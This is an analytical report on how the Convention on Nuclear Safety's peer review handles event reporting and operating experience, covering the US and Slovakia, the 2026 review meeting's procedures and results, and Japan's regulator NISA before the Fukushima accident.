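The NRC says its staff screen every reactor event that other countries post on the INES website, along with reports from the IRS, the restricted international database. They decide how much follow-up each event needs based on its safety significance and whether it could apply to American plants. If an issue is significant and could affect many plants, specialists examine it in depth and look for similar past events. The NRC may then send a notice to the industry, change its inspection procedures or propose a new rule.

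In turn, the NRC sends the IRS its relevant notices to the industry and "selected" event reports that have attracted international interest. This is a questionable way to select them, because a foreign engineer may learn more from an obscure relay fault they would otherwise never hear of than from a fire that was already in the news.

UJD SR writes mostly about the operator. Slovenské elektrárne takes foreign events from the databases of the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and handles them under an internal directive. This section of the report seems not to have been checked very carefully. It describes the process twice in almost the same words, and the second version also lists INPRO, an IAEA project on innovative reactors, as a source of operating experience, probably a slip for INPO.

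Two further charts show how many foreign events each plant analysed in a year and how many corrective actions it adopted, on scales that run to 250 and 300. If the charts are accurate, the plants put real effort into this work. But a new pump and a reworded procedure each count as one action, and in this section UJD SR does not name any foreign event or say what a plant changed because of one.

UJD SR is more specific about how the operator follows up its own events. A commission meets as soon as the shift supervisor reports a serious enough event. It identifies the direct cause and sends its minutes to the regulator as a preliminary report. A separate team then looks for root causes. Six to twelve months after the last corrective action, someone who took no part in the analysis checks whether the actions worked. This check is valuable because an operator can complete every corrective action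 and still have the same failure again.

Both countries made changes after the Fukushima accident. The NRC ordered the operators of every American power reactor to prepare for extreme events that affect all the reactors at a site for an indefinite period. Its inspectors confirmed that the operators had done so, and it later turned the order into a general rule. In 2015 the commissioners decided to keep guidelines for managing severe accidents voluntary, and each operator committed in writing to maintain them.

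Before Fukushima, accident planning in Slovakia assumed that a severe accident would affect only one reactor at a time. Slovenské elektrárne then analysed simultaneous accidents at all the reactors on a site, finishing by the end of 2015, and revised its severe accident guidelines.

But Fukushima is an easy test, because no regulator could have ignored it. Article 19 is mostly about small events that a regulator could easily overlook, and neither country's section on operating experience describes a foreign report of such an event leading to a change at a plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey after Forsmark was much more informative on this point, because readers could compare how countries had responded to the same event.

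### What stays with the operators

Operators in both countries know about many more events than their regulators do. UJD SR acknowledges that Slovenské elektrárne investigates "a far higher number" of issues than it reports, but gives no figure. Since 2010, the operator has recorded every deviation in a single computer system. It analyses near misses much as it does reportable events, though less thoroughly when the risk is low, and looks for trends across them.

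UJD SR said in its answers that it tracks 13 safety indicators, while the operator uses 60, including those 13. Both use the same warning levels for the shared 13, and the regulator knows how the operator sets limits for the others.

According to one answer, the Bohunice plant tested early AI models for coding its reports of events, deficiencies and near misses, but gave up because the models were not good or reliable enough. Staff now use newer AI tools individually for tasks such as drafting and reviewing text, but neither the plant nor the regulator has formally adopted AI.

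In the United States, operators report minor events and equipment failures to INPO's database. INPO shares the data with all its members but, according to the NRC, only "in a limited fashion" with the regulator. INPO says that plant staff speak frankly because they expect INPO to use the information privately and constructively, and that misuse by outsiders would make such information harder to obtain.

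This argument is plausible, but the drawback is that nobody outside the industry can check whether INPO's members learn from these events. INPO's evaluations also affect what its members pay for insurance. That gives a plant a reason to fix its problems, but it could also tempt managers to play them down.

The industry wants to halve the number of consequential events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering, compared with 2021. INPO admits that this is "proving to be challenging", but again it gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how far the industry is from its target.

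### What other countries asked Slovakia

Slovakia published the 131 questions and comments it received, with its answers but without the names of the countries that asked. Seven were listed under Article 19. They dealt with operating limits, maintenance, the review of documents, long-term operation and severe accidents, and none was about reporting events or learning from them. In some of the other comments, countries complained that charts and diagrams elsewhere in the report were hard to read, but no country asked for the numbers behind the charts of reported events.

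This is a weakness in the review, because the missing numbers would have been easy to request and supply. The reviewers may have been satisfied with the Slovak system, or known that they would learn little from the totals. Many of the questions were about earthquakes, extreme weather and new reactors, so the reviewers may also have preferred to spend their time on larger risks.

Peer review can evidently catch errors that are visible in a report's text. In four questions or comments, reviewers pointed out a passage that described work due in 2022 as still to come. UJD SR confirmed that the work was complete and, in one of its answers, admitted that parts of another section were out of date or inaccurate, including the explanation of a figure for extreme rainfall.

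Peer review worked less well when a question invited Slovakia to volunteer a weakness. One country asked whether the operator's safety assessments had found "any systemic weaknesses" worth sharing with the other parties. Slovakia's regulator, UJD SR, named none and replied that when a trend gets worse, the operator reviews the measures already taken and may add others. Another answer, on whether Slovakia planned to update its rules on natural hazards, only repeats the question. This looks like a copying error, but it left the country that asked without an answer.

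Specific questions got more useful answers. One country asked what had changed since 2020, when some components installed at Mochovce 3 and 4 were found to be made of material that did not meet the specifications. UJD SR replied that checks on incoming metal and steel products now include X-ray measurements of their chemical composition, and that deliveries that do not match their certificates are rejected. When asked about recent trends in human error, UJD SR named the three areas that most needed improvement during the 2025 maintenance shutdowns: lifting loads, handling and storing substances, and having colleagues check each other's work.

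Two questions were about the findings of an IAEA peer review mission to Bohunice V2 in November 2023. UJD SR replied that the team had made 12 recommendations and 5 suggestions, in areas that included operating experience feedback. The operator had adopted 146 corrective measures in response, and the experts were due to return in June 2026 to check whether the measures worked.

The visitors had therefore found something to improve in the programme that the national report describes without mentioning any fault. UJD SR did not explain what needed improving, and the published answers contain no follow-up question.

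## How the 2026 review meeting examined national reports

The written questions to Slovakia were one step in a review that took 19 months. It began with an organisational meeting in Vienna on 5 September 2024 and ended on 24 April 2026, the last day of the tenth review meeting. The parties follow guidelines they wrote themselves, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/571. The ninth revision applied to this review, and the IAEA published its Chinese edition as *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025).

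Some of the rules were new. On 3 and 4 September 2024, just before the organisational meeting, the parties held an extraordinary meeting and adopted 13 proposals for changing the review, including how to sort the parties into groups and how to identify good practices. According to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024), the growing number of parties had made the process harder to run.

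### The timetable

The guidelines set each deadline by counting back from the review meeting. The dates marked "about" in this table come from that count.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Parties form groups and elect officers |
| 1 September 2025 | National reports due |
| 15 December 2025 | Written questions and comments due |
| About 13 February 2026 | Analysis of the questions due |
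| About 27 February 2026 | Last date for the officers to agree on a common approach |
| 16 March 2026 | Written answers due |
| About 30 March 2026 | Draft findings due |
| 13 to 24 April 2026 | Review meeting |

This gave the parties 15 weeks to read one another's reports, which is not long for a small regulator, but France had the resources to be thorough. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that a team drawn mainly from the French regulator's regional divisions sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions, and its regulator and operators prepared the answers.

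Questions and answers go into a restricted database that every party can read. If a question arrives after the deadline, the country concerned can ignore it unless both that country and the chair of its group agree to accept it. A coordinator in each group sorts the questions by article of the Convention and looks for trends, so that the group can concentrate on the important ones in discussion.

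### Sorting 98 parties into seven groups

In 2026 the parties split into seven Country Groups of 14 members each, because they could not discuss every report in detail in a single room. The groups met in parallel during the first week, and each read its own members' reports in full.

At their first review meeting, the parties decided against giving each group a single subject to follow through every country's report. Reading whole reports shows how a country's laws, regulator and operators fit together, and it lets governments send fewer experts. But it means no group compares how all the parties handle one subject, such as event reporting, the way the survey after Forsmark compared responses to one event.

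To form the groups, the secretariat first puts the parties into four categories:

- Category 1 is for large nuclear programmes.
- Category 2 is for small programmes, including countries still building their first plant.
- Category 3 is for parties with no plant that have announced plans for one, or that volunteer to report on other civil reactors.
- Category 4 is for parties with no plant and no announced plans that choose the minimum report. This covers only Article 16(3), on preparing for an emergency at a plant in a neighbouring country.

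The parties then draw lots to form the seven groups. They assign the parties in Category 1 one by one across the groups, then those in Category 2, and so on. If three of the seven parties with the most reactors end up in the same group, they repeat the draw. Each group should have at least four parties with operating plants.

The draw put China and the United States together in Country Group 5, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026) shows. The other members were Switzerland, South Africa, Mexico and nine countries without nuclear power plants, including Estonia and Sri Lanka. China and the United States therefore each had a say in the findings on the other. The previous revision, the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), would have kept the two apart because it put the countries with the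 most operating reactors in separate groups.

### Who chairs the groups and who may speak

Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator and a rapporteur, who writes up the findings. The parties elect these officers at the organisational meeting and never assign them to their own country's group. Olivier Dubois, a commissioner at France's ASNR, chaired the group that reviewed Ukraine, Canada, Romania and 11 other countries, but not France. The vice-chair and the rapporteur should also have no personal or national interest in any country in the group.

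All members of a group may speak. Parties from other groups may join the discussion of a country's report only if they sent a substantive written question or comment on it before the deadline. Everyone else may watch but not take part. The 33 parties that sent no written questions in 2026 could therefore speak only in their own groups.

National regulators should lead the delegations, and operators can attend. When France presented on 17 April, both the regulator and EDF spoke. The country under review starts each session with a short presentation, which should cover changes in its nuclear programme, progress on earlier findings and significant events since the last meeting. It then responds to the written questions, and the group discusses them along with the report.

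At this stage, a group could press a country about a particular incident. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, told Country Group 5 about its oversight of significant events, but the group's published findings do not identify those events or record any discussion of them.

### How the group agrees its findings

Before the meeting, the rapporteur drafts a Country Review Report for each member of the group, using the national report, the other parties' comments and the coordinator's analysis. Members can comment on the draft, and the rapporteur edits it during the session. The group settles the final text of each report when it finishes discussing the country.

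The group agrees on its findings by consensus. The country under review is a full member, and the guidelines contain no exception for it, so it can apparently block a finding about itself. In many cases the country has also proposed its own Challenges, which are findings about difficult tasks or weaknesses.

Under the 2023 revision, a Country Review Report was supposed to include points of disagreement and any areas of concern. The ninth revision omits this instruction, although rapporteurs should still mention disagreements when they present their group's results to all the parties. The omission seems unhelpful, because a group that can't agree on a criticism could at least record that some members made it.

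Country Review Reports also contain a narrow finding on compliance. In the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026), Country Group 6 concluded that Sweden complied with Article 5 by submitting a report, with Article 24.1 by attending the meeting, and with Article 20.3 by giving a presentation and answering questions. Belgium and Switzerland received the same three findings. None of these findings concerns Article 19 or any other article on how a country runs or regulates its plants.

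VATESI, the Lithuanian regulator, announced in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that all the participants agreed Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations. But if Lithuania's group used the same template, the formal finding was that Lithuania had taken part.

### The four kinds of finding

The Country Groups record four kinds of finding. The ninth revision defines them, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026) reproduces the definitions in English.

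| Finding | Definition | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A difficult issue for the party, which may be a demanding task beyond its daily work, or a weakness it needs to remedy | Switzerland should establish a national strategy for nuclear skills |
| Suggestion | An area for improvement, where the party needs to act to implement its obligations better | Sweden should keep developing its system of technical support organisations |
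| Area of Good Performance | A commendable practice, policy or programme that the party has carried out effectively, even if others have done the same | Belgium added an emergency level that triggers protective action without waiting for an assessment |
| Good Practice | A new or revised practice, policy or programme that contributes significantly to safety, has worked in at least one country, is not yet widespread and would suit others with similar programmes | France's nuclear industry has a plan to anticipate its staffing needs |

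By definition, a Challenge can be either a big job or "a weakness that needs to be remediated". One of Belgium's Challenges is to manage the work needed to keep two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running for longer, which is a big job but not a criticism. Another, how to fund the regulator once plants close, is much closer to a weakness. The total number of Challenges is therefore a poor guide to how many weaknesses the groups found.

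A Suggestion is by definition more clearly critical, because it concerns the party's obligations under the Convention. In practice, its wording can be very gentle. Sweden's only Suggestion, for example, begins with "Continue pursuing".

### What happens to a Challenge three years later

A party should explain in its next national report what it has done about each Challenge. Other parties can comment on whether it has done enough, and the new Country Group then marks the Challenge as open or closed.

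This new group has mostly different members because the parties change the groups at every meeting, so that delegations learn about a wide range of nuclear programmes. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Netherlands* (2023) lists 12 other countries in the group that reviewed the Netherlands that year. Only one of them, Australia, was in the Dutch group in 2026. New reviewers may notice things that the earlier group missed, but probably know less about why it was worried.

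Four countries' results show how the follow-up works:

| Country | Challenge from 2023 | Decision in 2026 | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Build up skills at the regulator and the operators | Closed for the regulator's skills | New Challenge: the government should adopt a national skills strategy |
| Switzerland | Shortage of qualified staff | Closed | New Challenge: establish a national skills strategy |
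| Belgium | Secure the regulator's future funding | Open | Same Challenge carried forward |
| Netherlands | Three Challenges | All closed | Two new Challenges that partly continue them |

Sweden's regulator grew from 315 employees at the end of 2023 to 394 two years later, after the government increased its funding. However, Sweden still had no national strategy for nuclear skills, and peer reviewers were still asking for one in 2026. IAEA missions had made recommendations on this subject in 2012 and 2022, and the regulator had sent the government a proposal in 2022.

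Switzerland's case is similar. Country Group 5 closed the country's Challenge because the government, the regulator and the industry had all taken concrete steps. ENSI, the regulator, had added the equivalent of 20 full-time staff since 2022, and a study found little risk of losing expertise over the next five to ten years. The group then opened a new Challenge on the lack of a national strategy.

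Belgium had done less about its regulator's funding. The law allows the state to give the regulator grants, but nobody had yet settled the practical arrangements. Country Group 3 left Belgium's Challenge on funding open and closed two others, one of them on completing a study of earthquake risk.

A Challenge can therefore be "closed" when only part of the problem has been solved. In Sweden and Switzerland, the unfinished part got a new title and will come up again in 2029, while in Belgium it kept the old title. A reader who counted only closed Challenges would wrongly conclude that Switzerland had solved its whole problem. The distinction matters less for the next review, since all three countries will have to report on what is left.

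In the Netherlands, the review's findings also reach parliament. In June 2026 the Dutch infrastructure ministry sent members the country's review results with a letter, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (2026). The ministry wrote that the 2023 Challenges were closed and that the new ones concerned staffing at the regulator and timely changes to the law, both in preparation for new nuclear projects. It promised to describe progress in its report for the 2029 meeting. According to an earlier letter, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, the four Challenges from 2017 were complete. Members of parliament can therefore follow the findings from one meeting to the next and, unlike a Country Group, have power over laws and budgets.

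It is much harder to show that the review caused any of these improvements. Sweden wants to build new reactors and would have needed more regulatory staff anyway. The Swedish regulator had also asked for a national skills strategy before the 2023 meeting, so the Challenge supported an existing request.

Regulators lead the delegations, and the remaining Challenges in Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland all call for action that depends at least partly on the government. A regulator that wants more money or a national strategy can use the support of a dozen countries to make its case at home, which may be one of the more useful effects of the process. But the same arrangement gives a regulator much less reason to volunteer a Challenge about its own mistakes.

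None of the Challenges or Suggestions for these four countries is about reporting events or learning from them, although Belgium and the Netherlands both had relevant developments to discuss. In July 2025 Belgium's regulator issued a binding regulation on how operators must notify it of significant events. Country Group 3 included this in a list of legal changes, without comment. The Dutch ministry told parliament in the same letter that operators had reported 18 events in 2025. Two were fuel leaks at the Borssele plant, which stayed within permitted limits but which the regulator said needed extra attention. The Challenges for the Netherlands are about future projects.

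### The results of the 2026 review

The parties sent one another 5,481 written questions, about 64 for each report. Belgium received 74, Sweden 127 and France more than 240. Lithuania received 53, although it was reporting for the first time as a country without a nuclear installation. It had removed the last spent fuel from its closed reactors in 2022. Its report was mainly about emergencies, including a possible accident at the plant in neighbouring Belarus.

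| Written questions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered on time | 5,246 | 95.7% |
| Answered late | 156 | 2.8% |
| Not answered | 79 | 1.4% |

These are good figures for a process without penalties, but they measure only whether a reply arrived. Slovakia's reply to the question about natural hazards, which merely repeated the question, would count as an answer.

The Country Groups recorded 229 findings about things done well (22 Good Practices and 207 Areas of Good Performance) and 221 about things that need work (164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions). Seventy-nine parties presented reports, so each received on average about two Challenges and less than one Suggestion.

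The total of 164 Challenges may be slightly unreliable, because it is unclear whether it includes old Challenges that remained open. Belgium's Country Review Report, for example, lists two Challenges in its summary, including one carried forward from 2023, but only the new one in its section on results.

The parties also agreed on five problems that many of them share: keeping enough skilled staff, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear safety work, emergency preparedness, and reliable supply chains. Each party should discuss these in its next report where they apply. Event reporting is not on the list, perhaps because the parties think it works well. But dividing the reports among groups also makes it hard to notice a common weakness in one article.

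### Who did not take part

Many Contracting Parties missed part of the review, and the Summary Report lists them. Most of these gaps matter much less when countries with nuclear power plants are considered separately from those without. The 37 parties counted as having plants include countries that are building their first plant or have only closed ones.

| | All 98 parties | 37 with plants | 61 without plants |
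|---|---|---|---|
| Sent no report | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Sent a late report | 11 | 1 (China) | 10 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 | 2 (Kazakhstan and Mexico) | 31 |
| Did not respond to written questions | 3 | 1 (Bangladesh) | 2 |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Did not attend | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Every party with a nuclear power plant sent a report, came to Vienna and presented it. This is the best evidence in the figures that the process works, because these are the countries whose reactors could have an accident. Nine parties, none of which has a nuclear power plant, took part in none of these stages: Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Madagascar, Mali and Myanmar.

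The three exceptions among countries with working plants or plants under construction deserve more attention than the long lists of absentees. China has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, so the other parties had a lot to read in less time than usual. The Summary Report does not say when China's report arrived, but China did respond to the questions it received.

Bangladesh's failure to respond to written questions is more worrying, because it is building its first nuclear power plant and countries in that position probably have the most to gain from others' experience. Lebanon and Tunisia didn't respond either, but they had sent no reports to ask about, so most of the 79 unanswered questions were probably for Bangladesh. Bangladesh's delegation did give a presentation, so its group at least had a chance to ask again in person.

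Mexico, which has an operating plant, and Kazakhstan, whose only power reactor closed in 1999, asked no questions. This broke no rule, because parties do not have to ask any.

About half of the countries without nuclear power plants asked no questions. This is some loss to the review, because these countries have no reactors of their own to protect from criticism. However, reading thousands of pages about reactor safety is a lot to expect of an official in a country that has never had a reactor.

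Countries that join late can also miss much of the written review even if they report on time. Mongolia and Uzbekistan became parties after the organisational meeting, so their reports were due 90 days before the review meeting, about a month after the deadline for questions. Mongolia reported on time, but Uzbekistan sent its report on 2 March 2026, six weeks before the meeting.

The largest gap is Iran, which the participation figures do not cover. It has a nuclear power plant at Bushehr but is not among the 98 parties, so it has no duty to report and nobody can question it through this process.

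### What happens to parties that stay away

Articles 5 and 24 legally require parties to send a report and attend the meeting. If a Country Group can find Sweden in compliance because it sent a report, it could by the same reasoning find Mali in breach because it sent none. The Contracting Parties avoid the language of breach and write instead that "a relatively high number" of parties only partially met their obligations in the review.

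Parties that do not take full part face mild consequences. The Summary Report names those that sent no report, reported late, asked no questions, gave no presentation or did not attend, but it mentions no fine, loss of voting rights or other penalty. It says that all parties are "highly encouraged" to attend and to take part in the whole cycle. The parties also asked the secretariat to keep training countries before the next meeting and to allow for absences when planning the timetable.

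The presidents of the previous two review meetings had noted the same problem, so encouragement has not yet solved it. Training may do more if countries stay away because they lack staff rather than because they object to the review. Liberia, for example, joined only in December 2024. A report on nuclear power plants is understandably a low priority for a few officials who cover everything from hospital X-ray machines to border checks.

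Under the guidelines, the Summary Report identifies the parties that submitted and presented reports but otherwise names no country. The pressure of being named therefore falls on the parties whose failures matter least for safety. Mali, which has no nuclear plants, is named for failing to report, while a country with a badly understaffed regulator is covered only by a general comment about staffing.

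### Uneven grading and the survey

The extraordinary meeting in 2024 introduced checklists to help the groups apply the same standards when they identified Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance. The checklists were only partly successful. The Contracting Parties report that groups still used different methods and reached different outcomes, and that more work is needed to achieve consistency.

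They give no examples, but the results for individual countries suggest what they may have had in mind. ONR (2026), the British nuclear regulator, announced that the United Kingdom had received five Good Practices, almost a quarter of the worldwide total. France received one, and Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland received none. The United Kingdom may have had more new ideas to offer, but the difference is large for countries with similarly experienced regulators.

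Grades for the same subject also differed between countries, for reasons that are unclear. France's plan for nuclear skills was a Good Practice, while Britain's was only an Area of Good Performance. For work on climate change, Britain received the Good Practice and France the Area of Good Performance. The programmes may differ in ways that justify this. Neither regulator identifies the group that reviewed its country, so the same group could have given the different grades.

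Inconsistent criticism would be more serious than inconsistent praise, which does little harm beyond making it harder to know which practices are worth copying. A country's list of Challenges would then depend partly on which group it happened to be assigned to. The checklists do not cover Challenges or Suggestions. Groups closed Challenges for Belgium and Switzerland in different ways, which suggests that the problem is real, though three or four countries are too few to show how common it is.

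Time may be part of the explanation. The parties had shortened the sessions for 2026, and the groups generally finished on time. Most, but not all, of the countries that gave presentations received questions from the floor. In Country Group 6, four of the 14 members gave no presentation. Albania and Angola attended without presenting, and Bahrain and Bolivia did not attend. Such gaps are hard to plan for, and the timetable will get tighter if more countries join.

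Alongside the reviews, a working group discussed nine proposals for improving the process. The parties also negotiated the text of the Summary Report. According to ENSI (2026), the debates were long and hard-fought, and many were about the war in Ukraine. France, Japan and Canada suggested that the next organisational meeting should have an opportunity to consider how to discuss which new reactor types the Convention covers, and the parties agreed.

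The parties also told the president and vice-presidents to survey the effectiveness of the review process, with a focus on the changes introduced for 2026. The survey could show whether shorter sessions left enough time for questions, or whether delegates found the new groups useful. It would be more informative if it also covered what each country had changed at home because of an earlier finding. The mandate is only about the process, however, so the parties may learn very little about whether the meetings make plants safer. Their next review meeting will run from 9 to 20 April 2029.

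## Japan's regulator under peer review before the Fukushima accident

Japan is the best-known case in which the Convention's peer review failed. Article 8 requires "an effective separation" between regulating nuclear energy and promoting or using it. From 2001 Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan described this arrangement to the other parties, and senior foreign regulators examined it in Tokyo. The arrangement was still in place at the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

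### NISA's place in the government

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was responsible for Japan's energy supply and for licensing its power reactors. Within METI, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE) planned the energy supply, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was a "special organization" attached to ANRE. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* traces this structure to a reorganisation of the whole central government in January 2001.

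The minister held legal power over reactors and could issue and revoke their licences. NISA did the regulatory work on the minister's behalf. The same minister was responsible both for expanding nuclear power and for deciding whether a given reactor was safe enough to run.

The main outside check on NISA was the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which had five commissioners appointed by the prime minister with parliament's consent. The NSC repeated NISA's reviews of licence applications and audited NISA's later work. It could also send the minister a formal recommendation through the prime minister, and first did so in October 2002, 24 years after its creation.

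A scandal at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, led to that first recommendation. TEPCO had falsified inspection records and hidden cracks at three plants. A former employee of an inspection contractor reported this to the government in July 2000, but NISA did not make it public until August 2002. TEPCO had also falsified a leak test at Fukushima Daiichi 1 with government inspectors present. NISA suspended that reactor for a year, so it could act against an operator once a case was public.

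### What Japan told the other parties

The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004) gave the other parties this account of the scandal, including the two-year delay. The report was fairly candid and gave reviewers good reason to ask about the regulator. On Article 8, the government wrote that NISA's functions were "substantially separated, by the law" from those of organisations promoting nuclear energy.

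The Government of Japan wrote in the prefaces to its 2004 and 2007 reports that it had tried to respond to the other parties' earlier questions, but neither preface lists those questions.

The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) gives the fullest defence of placing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) within the industry ministry. According to the report, the law defined NISA as the organisation that ensures nuclear safety, and NISA made its decisions alone or in consultation with the minister, "without involvement of" the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. NISA's director-general appointed and dismissed its staff, and the Nuclear Safety Commission supervised its work from outside the ministry.

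These are reasonable arguments that NISA was separate from ANRE, but not that it was separate from METI, because the minister NISA consulted was also in charge of promotion. The government also counted the Atomic Energy Commission among the independent bodies supervising regulators, although the commission's job was to plan the development and use of nuclear energy.

NISA prepared the 2010 report with several other organisations, including ANRE and the electricity companies' federation. Contributions from industry are normal, but NISA was supposed to be separate from ANRE.

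Article 8 requires a party to take "appropriate steps" to separate the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion, but does not forbid putting both functions in one ministry. Japan could therefore argue that two offices under one minister were separate enough, and the other parties had no agreed test to prove it wrong.

Japan reported well on Article 19. Its operators had reported 63 events to the regulator in three years, none above level 1 on the international scale. The government listed them all in one annex and set out its reporting criteria in another. That was more information than the United States or Slovakia provided in the corresponding sections of their 2025 reports. But a complete list of events can't show whether a regulator would order an expensive change that the industry opposed.

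### The IAEA's mission in 2007

In June 2007, at Japan's request, the IAEA sent ten senior regulators from nine countries to Tokyo for six days to review NISA. This Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, a peer review of a regulator instead of a plant, examined NISA much more closely than a review meeting can. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team, which included regulators from the United States, China, Germany and South Korea. The team interviewed officials, held discussions with ANRE and the industry, and watched an inspection at a nuclear plant.

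The team considered NISA's position in a formal policy discussion on the relations between NISA, the NSC, METI and ANRE. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) concluded that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE" and that this met the IAEA's requirements. It suggested only that the law "could" reflect the situation more clearly in future.

This finding has a serious gap because it covers only ANRE. The IAEA standard required a regulator to be effectively independent of any organisation that promoted nuclear technology, and the team noted that both METI and ANRE promoted it. On METI, the team observed that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. That is a weak safeguard, since the minister would also decide whether they conflicted.

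The team was more critical of the overlap between NISA and the NSC, whose responsibilities seemed "intertwined". Its main recommendation was to clarify each body's role, especially in writing safety guides. The team also wanted NISA to plan its future staffing, pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents, and keep its relations with industry frank but formal. It praised Japan for investigating major events thoroughly and making operators act on the results, which is much of what Article 19(vii) requires.

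### The review meeting of 2008

The parties met in Vienna ten months after the mission. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008), they noted that the separation between regulation and promotion "may not be fully effective" in some countries. They agreed that the matter needed further attention but named no country.

They were willing to discuss a particular country's regulator when there was an open conflict. Canada had recently restarted a research reactor that its regulator had stopped on safety grounds, and had removed the regulator's head. Na Seong-ho, the South Korean chair of Canada's Country Group, describes how the question of whether this breached the Convention became an international issue (나 [Na], 2008, *원자력안전협약회의와 6위국가의 역할*). Na had apparently also been on the 2007 mission to Japan.

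Japan left the meeting with seven Challenges, which its government listed in the 2010 report:

- Carry out an action plan based on the IAEA mission's advice, and prepare for a follow-up mission.
- Re-evaluate the earthquake safety of existing plants under new guidelines.
- Assess the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which an earthquake had damaged in July 2007.
- Finish a study of how to improve the inspection system.
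- Improve the periodic safety reviews of plants, taking account of possible back-fitting.
- Make more use of risk assessment in regulation.
- Reduce workers' total radiation dose.

None of them mentions the regulator's independence. If another party did question NISA's place in METI, the question does not appear in this list. The Challenge about the IAEA mission covered the subject only indirectly, through the mild suggestion about the law.

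The mission had probably made it harder to criticize NISA more strongly. The parties acknowledged in 2008 that they had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of what each country told them. In Japan's case, they also had the published opinion of ten senior regulators that NISA was independent enough. A delegate who had read only the national report was in a poor position to contradict those regulators.

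In a much more pointed Challenge, the reviewers asked Japan to consider back-fitting, which means requiring older plants to meet newer safety standards. Japan declined, replying that its plants had been designed with sufficient margin, so back-fitting "has not been institutionalized". It added that it assessed safety whenever important new knowledge about design emerged.

### What Japan had done by March 2011

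Japan acted on much of the mission's advice, as the 2010 report shows:

| What the mission advised | What Japan reported in September 2010 |
|---|---|
| Clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC | An advisory subcommittee had identified issues for NISA to address, but the regulatory system had not changed |
| Make NISA's independence from ANRE clearer in law | NISA was still a special organisation of ANRE |
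| Plan for future staffing | A training centre opened in 2008, and NISA adopted a new training system and an action plan in 2009 |
| Address human and organisational factors | NISA issued guidelines on safety culture in 2007 and on human factors in 2008 |
| Develop NISA's management system | NISA introduced a new system in 2007 and began publishing its annual goals in 2008 |

NISA made progress on the points it could largely handle itself, but the two that needed a decision by the wider government were still unresolved. Similar points were unresolved in Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland in 2026.

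Even NISA's progress on its own work is open to dispute. Japan introduced a new inspection system in January 2009, but Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA mission, said that Japan never acted on a problem with inspections that the 2007 team had raised. Perhaps the 2009 reform did not address that problem.

The IAEA's follow-up mission would have been the natural time to examine all this. Japan had planned to invite it in February 2010 but postponed it, saying that the visit would be more useful once NISA had carried out the subcommittee's proposals. The reason was plausible, but the postponement meant that nobody from outside checked the work before the accident. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later criticised the limited scope of the 2007 review and the government's failure to apply for the follow-up. It contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the regulator,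 SKI, sought an outside review of SKI's competence after an event at the Barsebäck plant and then acted on the advice.

In its 2010 report, the government wrote that "Japan has ensured implementation of the Convention on Nuclear Safety". Sweden had made much the same claim after Forsmark, so this was probably routine. The government's account of the regulator's independence is harder to excuse. In the summary, it told the other parties that it had acted, or was acting, on several issues from the 2008 meeting, including the regulator's independence, but in the chapter on Article 8 it wrote that the regulatory bodies and system "have not changed since the last report". The chapter describes better training and public information, but neither altered NISA's relationship with METI.

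A careful reviewer could have found this contradiction by comparing two passages in the report. However, the parties were not due to discuss the report until April 2011, after the accident had happened, so the 2008 meeting was the last one that could have led to changes beforehand.

### The investigation and the new regulator

After the accident, a team of nearly 20 IAEA experts visited Japan and stressed the importance of an independent regulator, *IAEA experts point to tsunami risks, regulatory body independence* (Tanaka, 2011) reported. Within three months of the accident, the Japanese government had told the IAEA that it would separate NISA from METI. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan says failed to act swiftly in nuclear crisis*, it also admitted that the number of bodies involved had left it unclear who was primarily responsible for citizens' safety in an emergency.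 The 2007 mission had asked Japan to clarify the roles of two of those bodies.

In 2007, an IAEA mission asked Japan for clearer roles but told it that NISA was already effectively independent. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) is therefore only half right in claiming that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice on independence and clear roles in 2007.

An independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, reached a very different conclusion in July 2012. It found that the regulators had failed to supervise nuclear safety and had fallen under the influence of the companies they regulated. It called their independence from those companies, and from the ministries that promoted nuclear energy, a mockery. Unlike the 2007 team, the commission had months to work, could demand documents and knew that an accident had occurred. Hindsight therefore explains some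 of the difference, but NISA's place in the government was just as visible in 2007.

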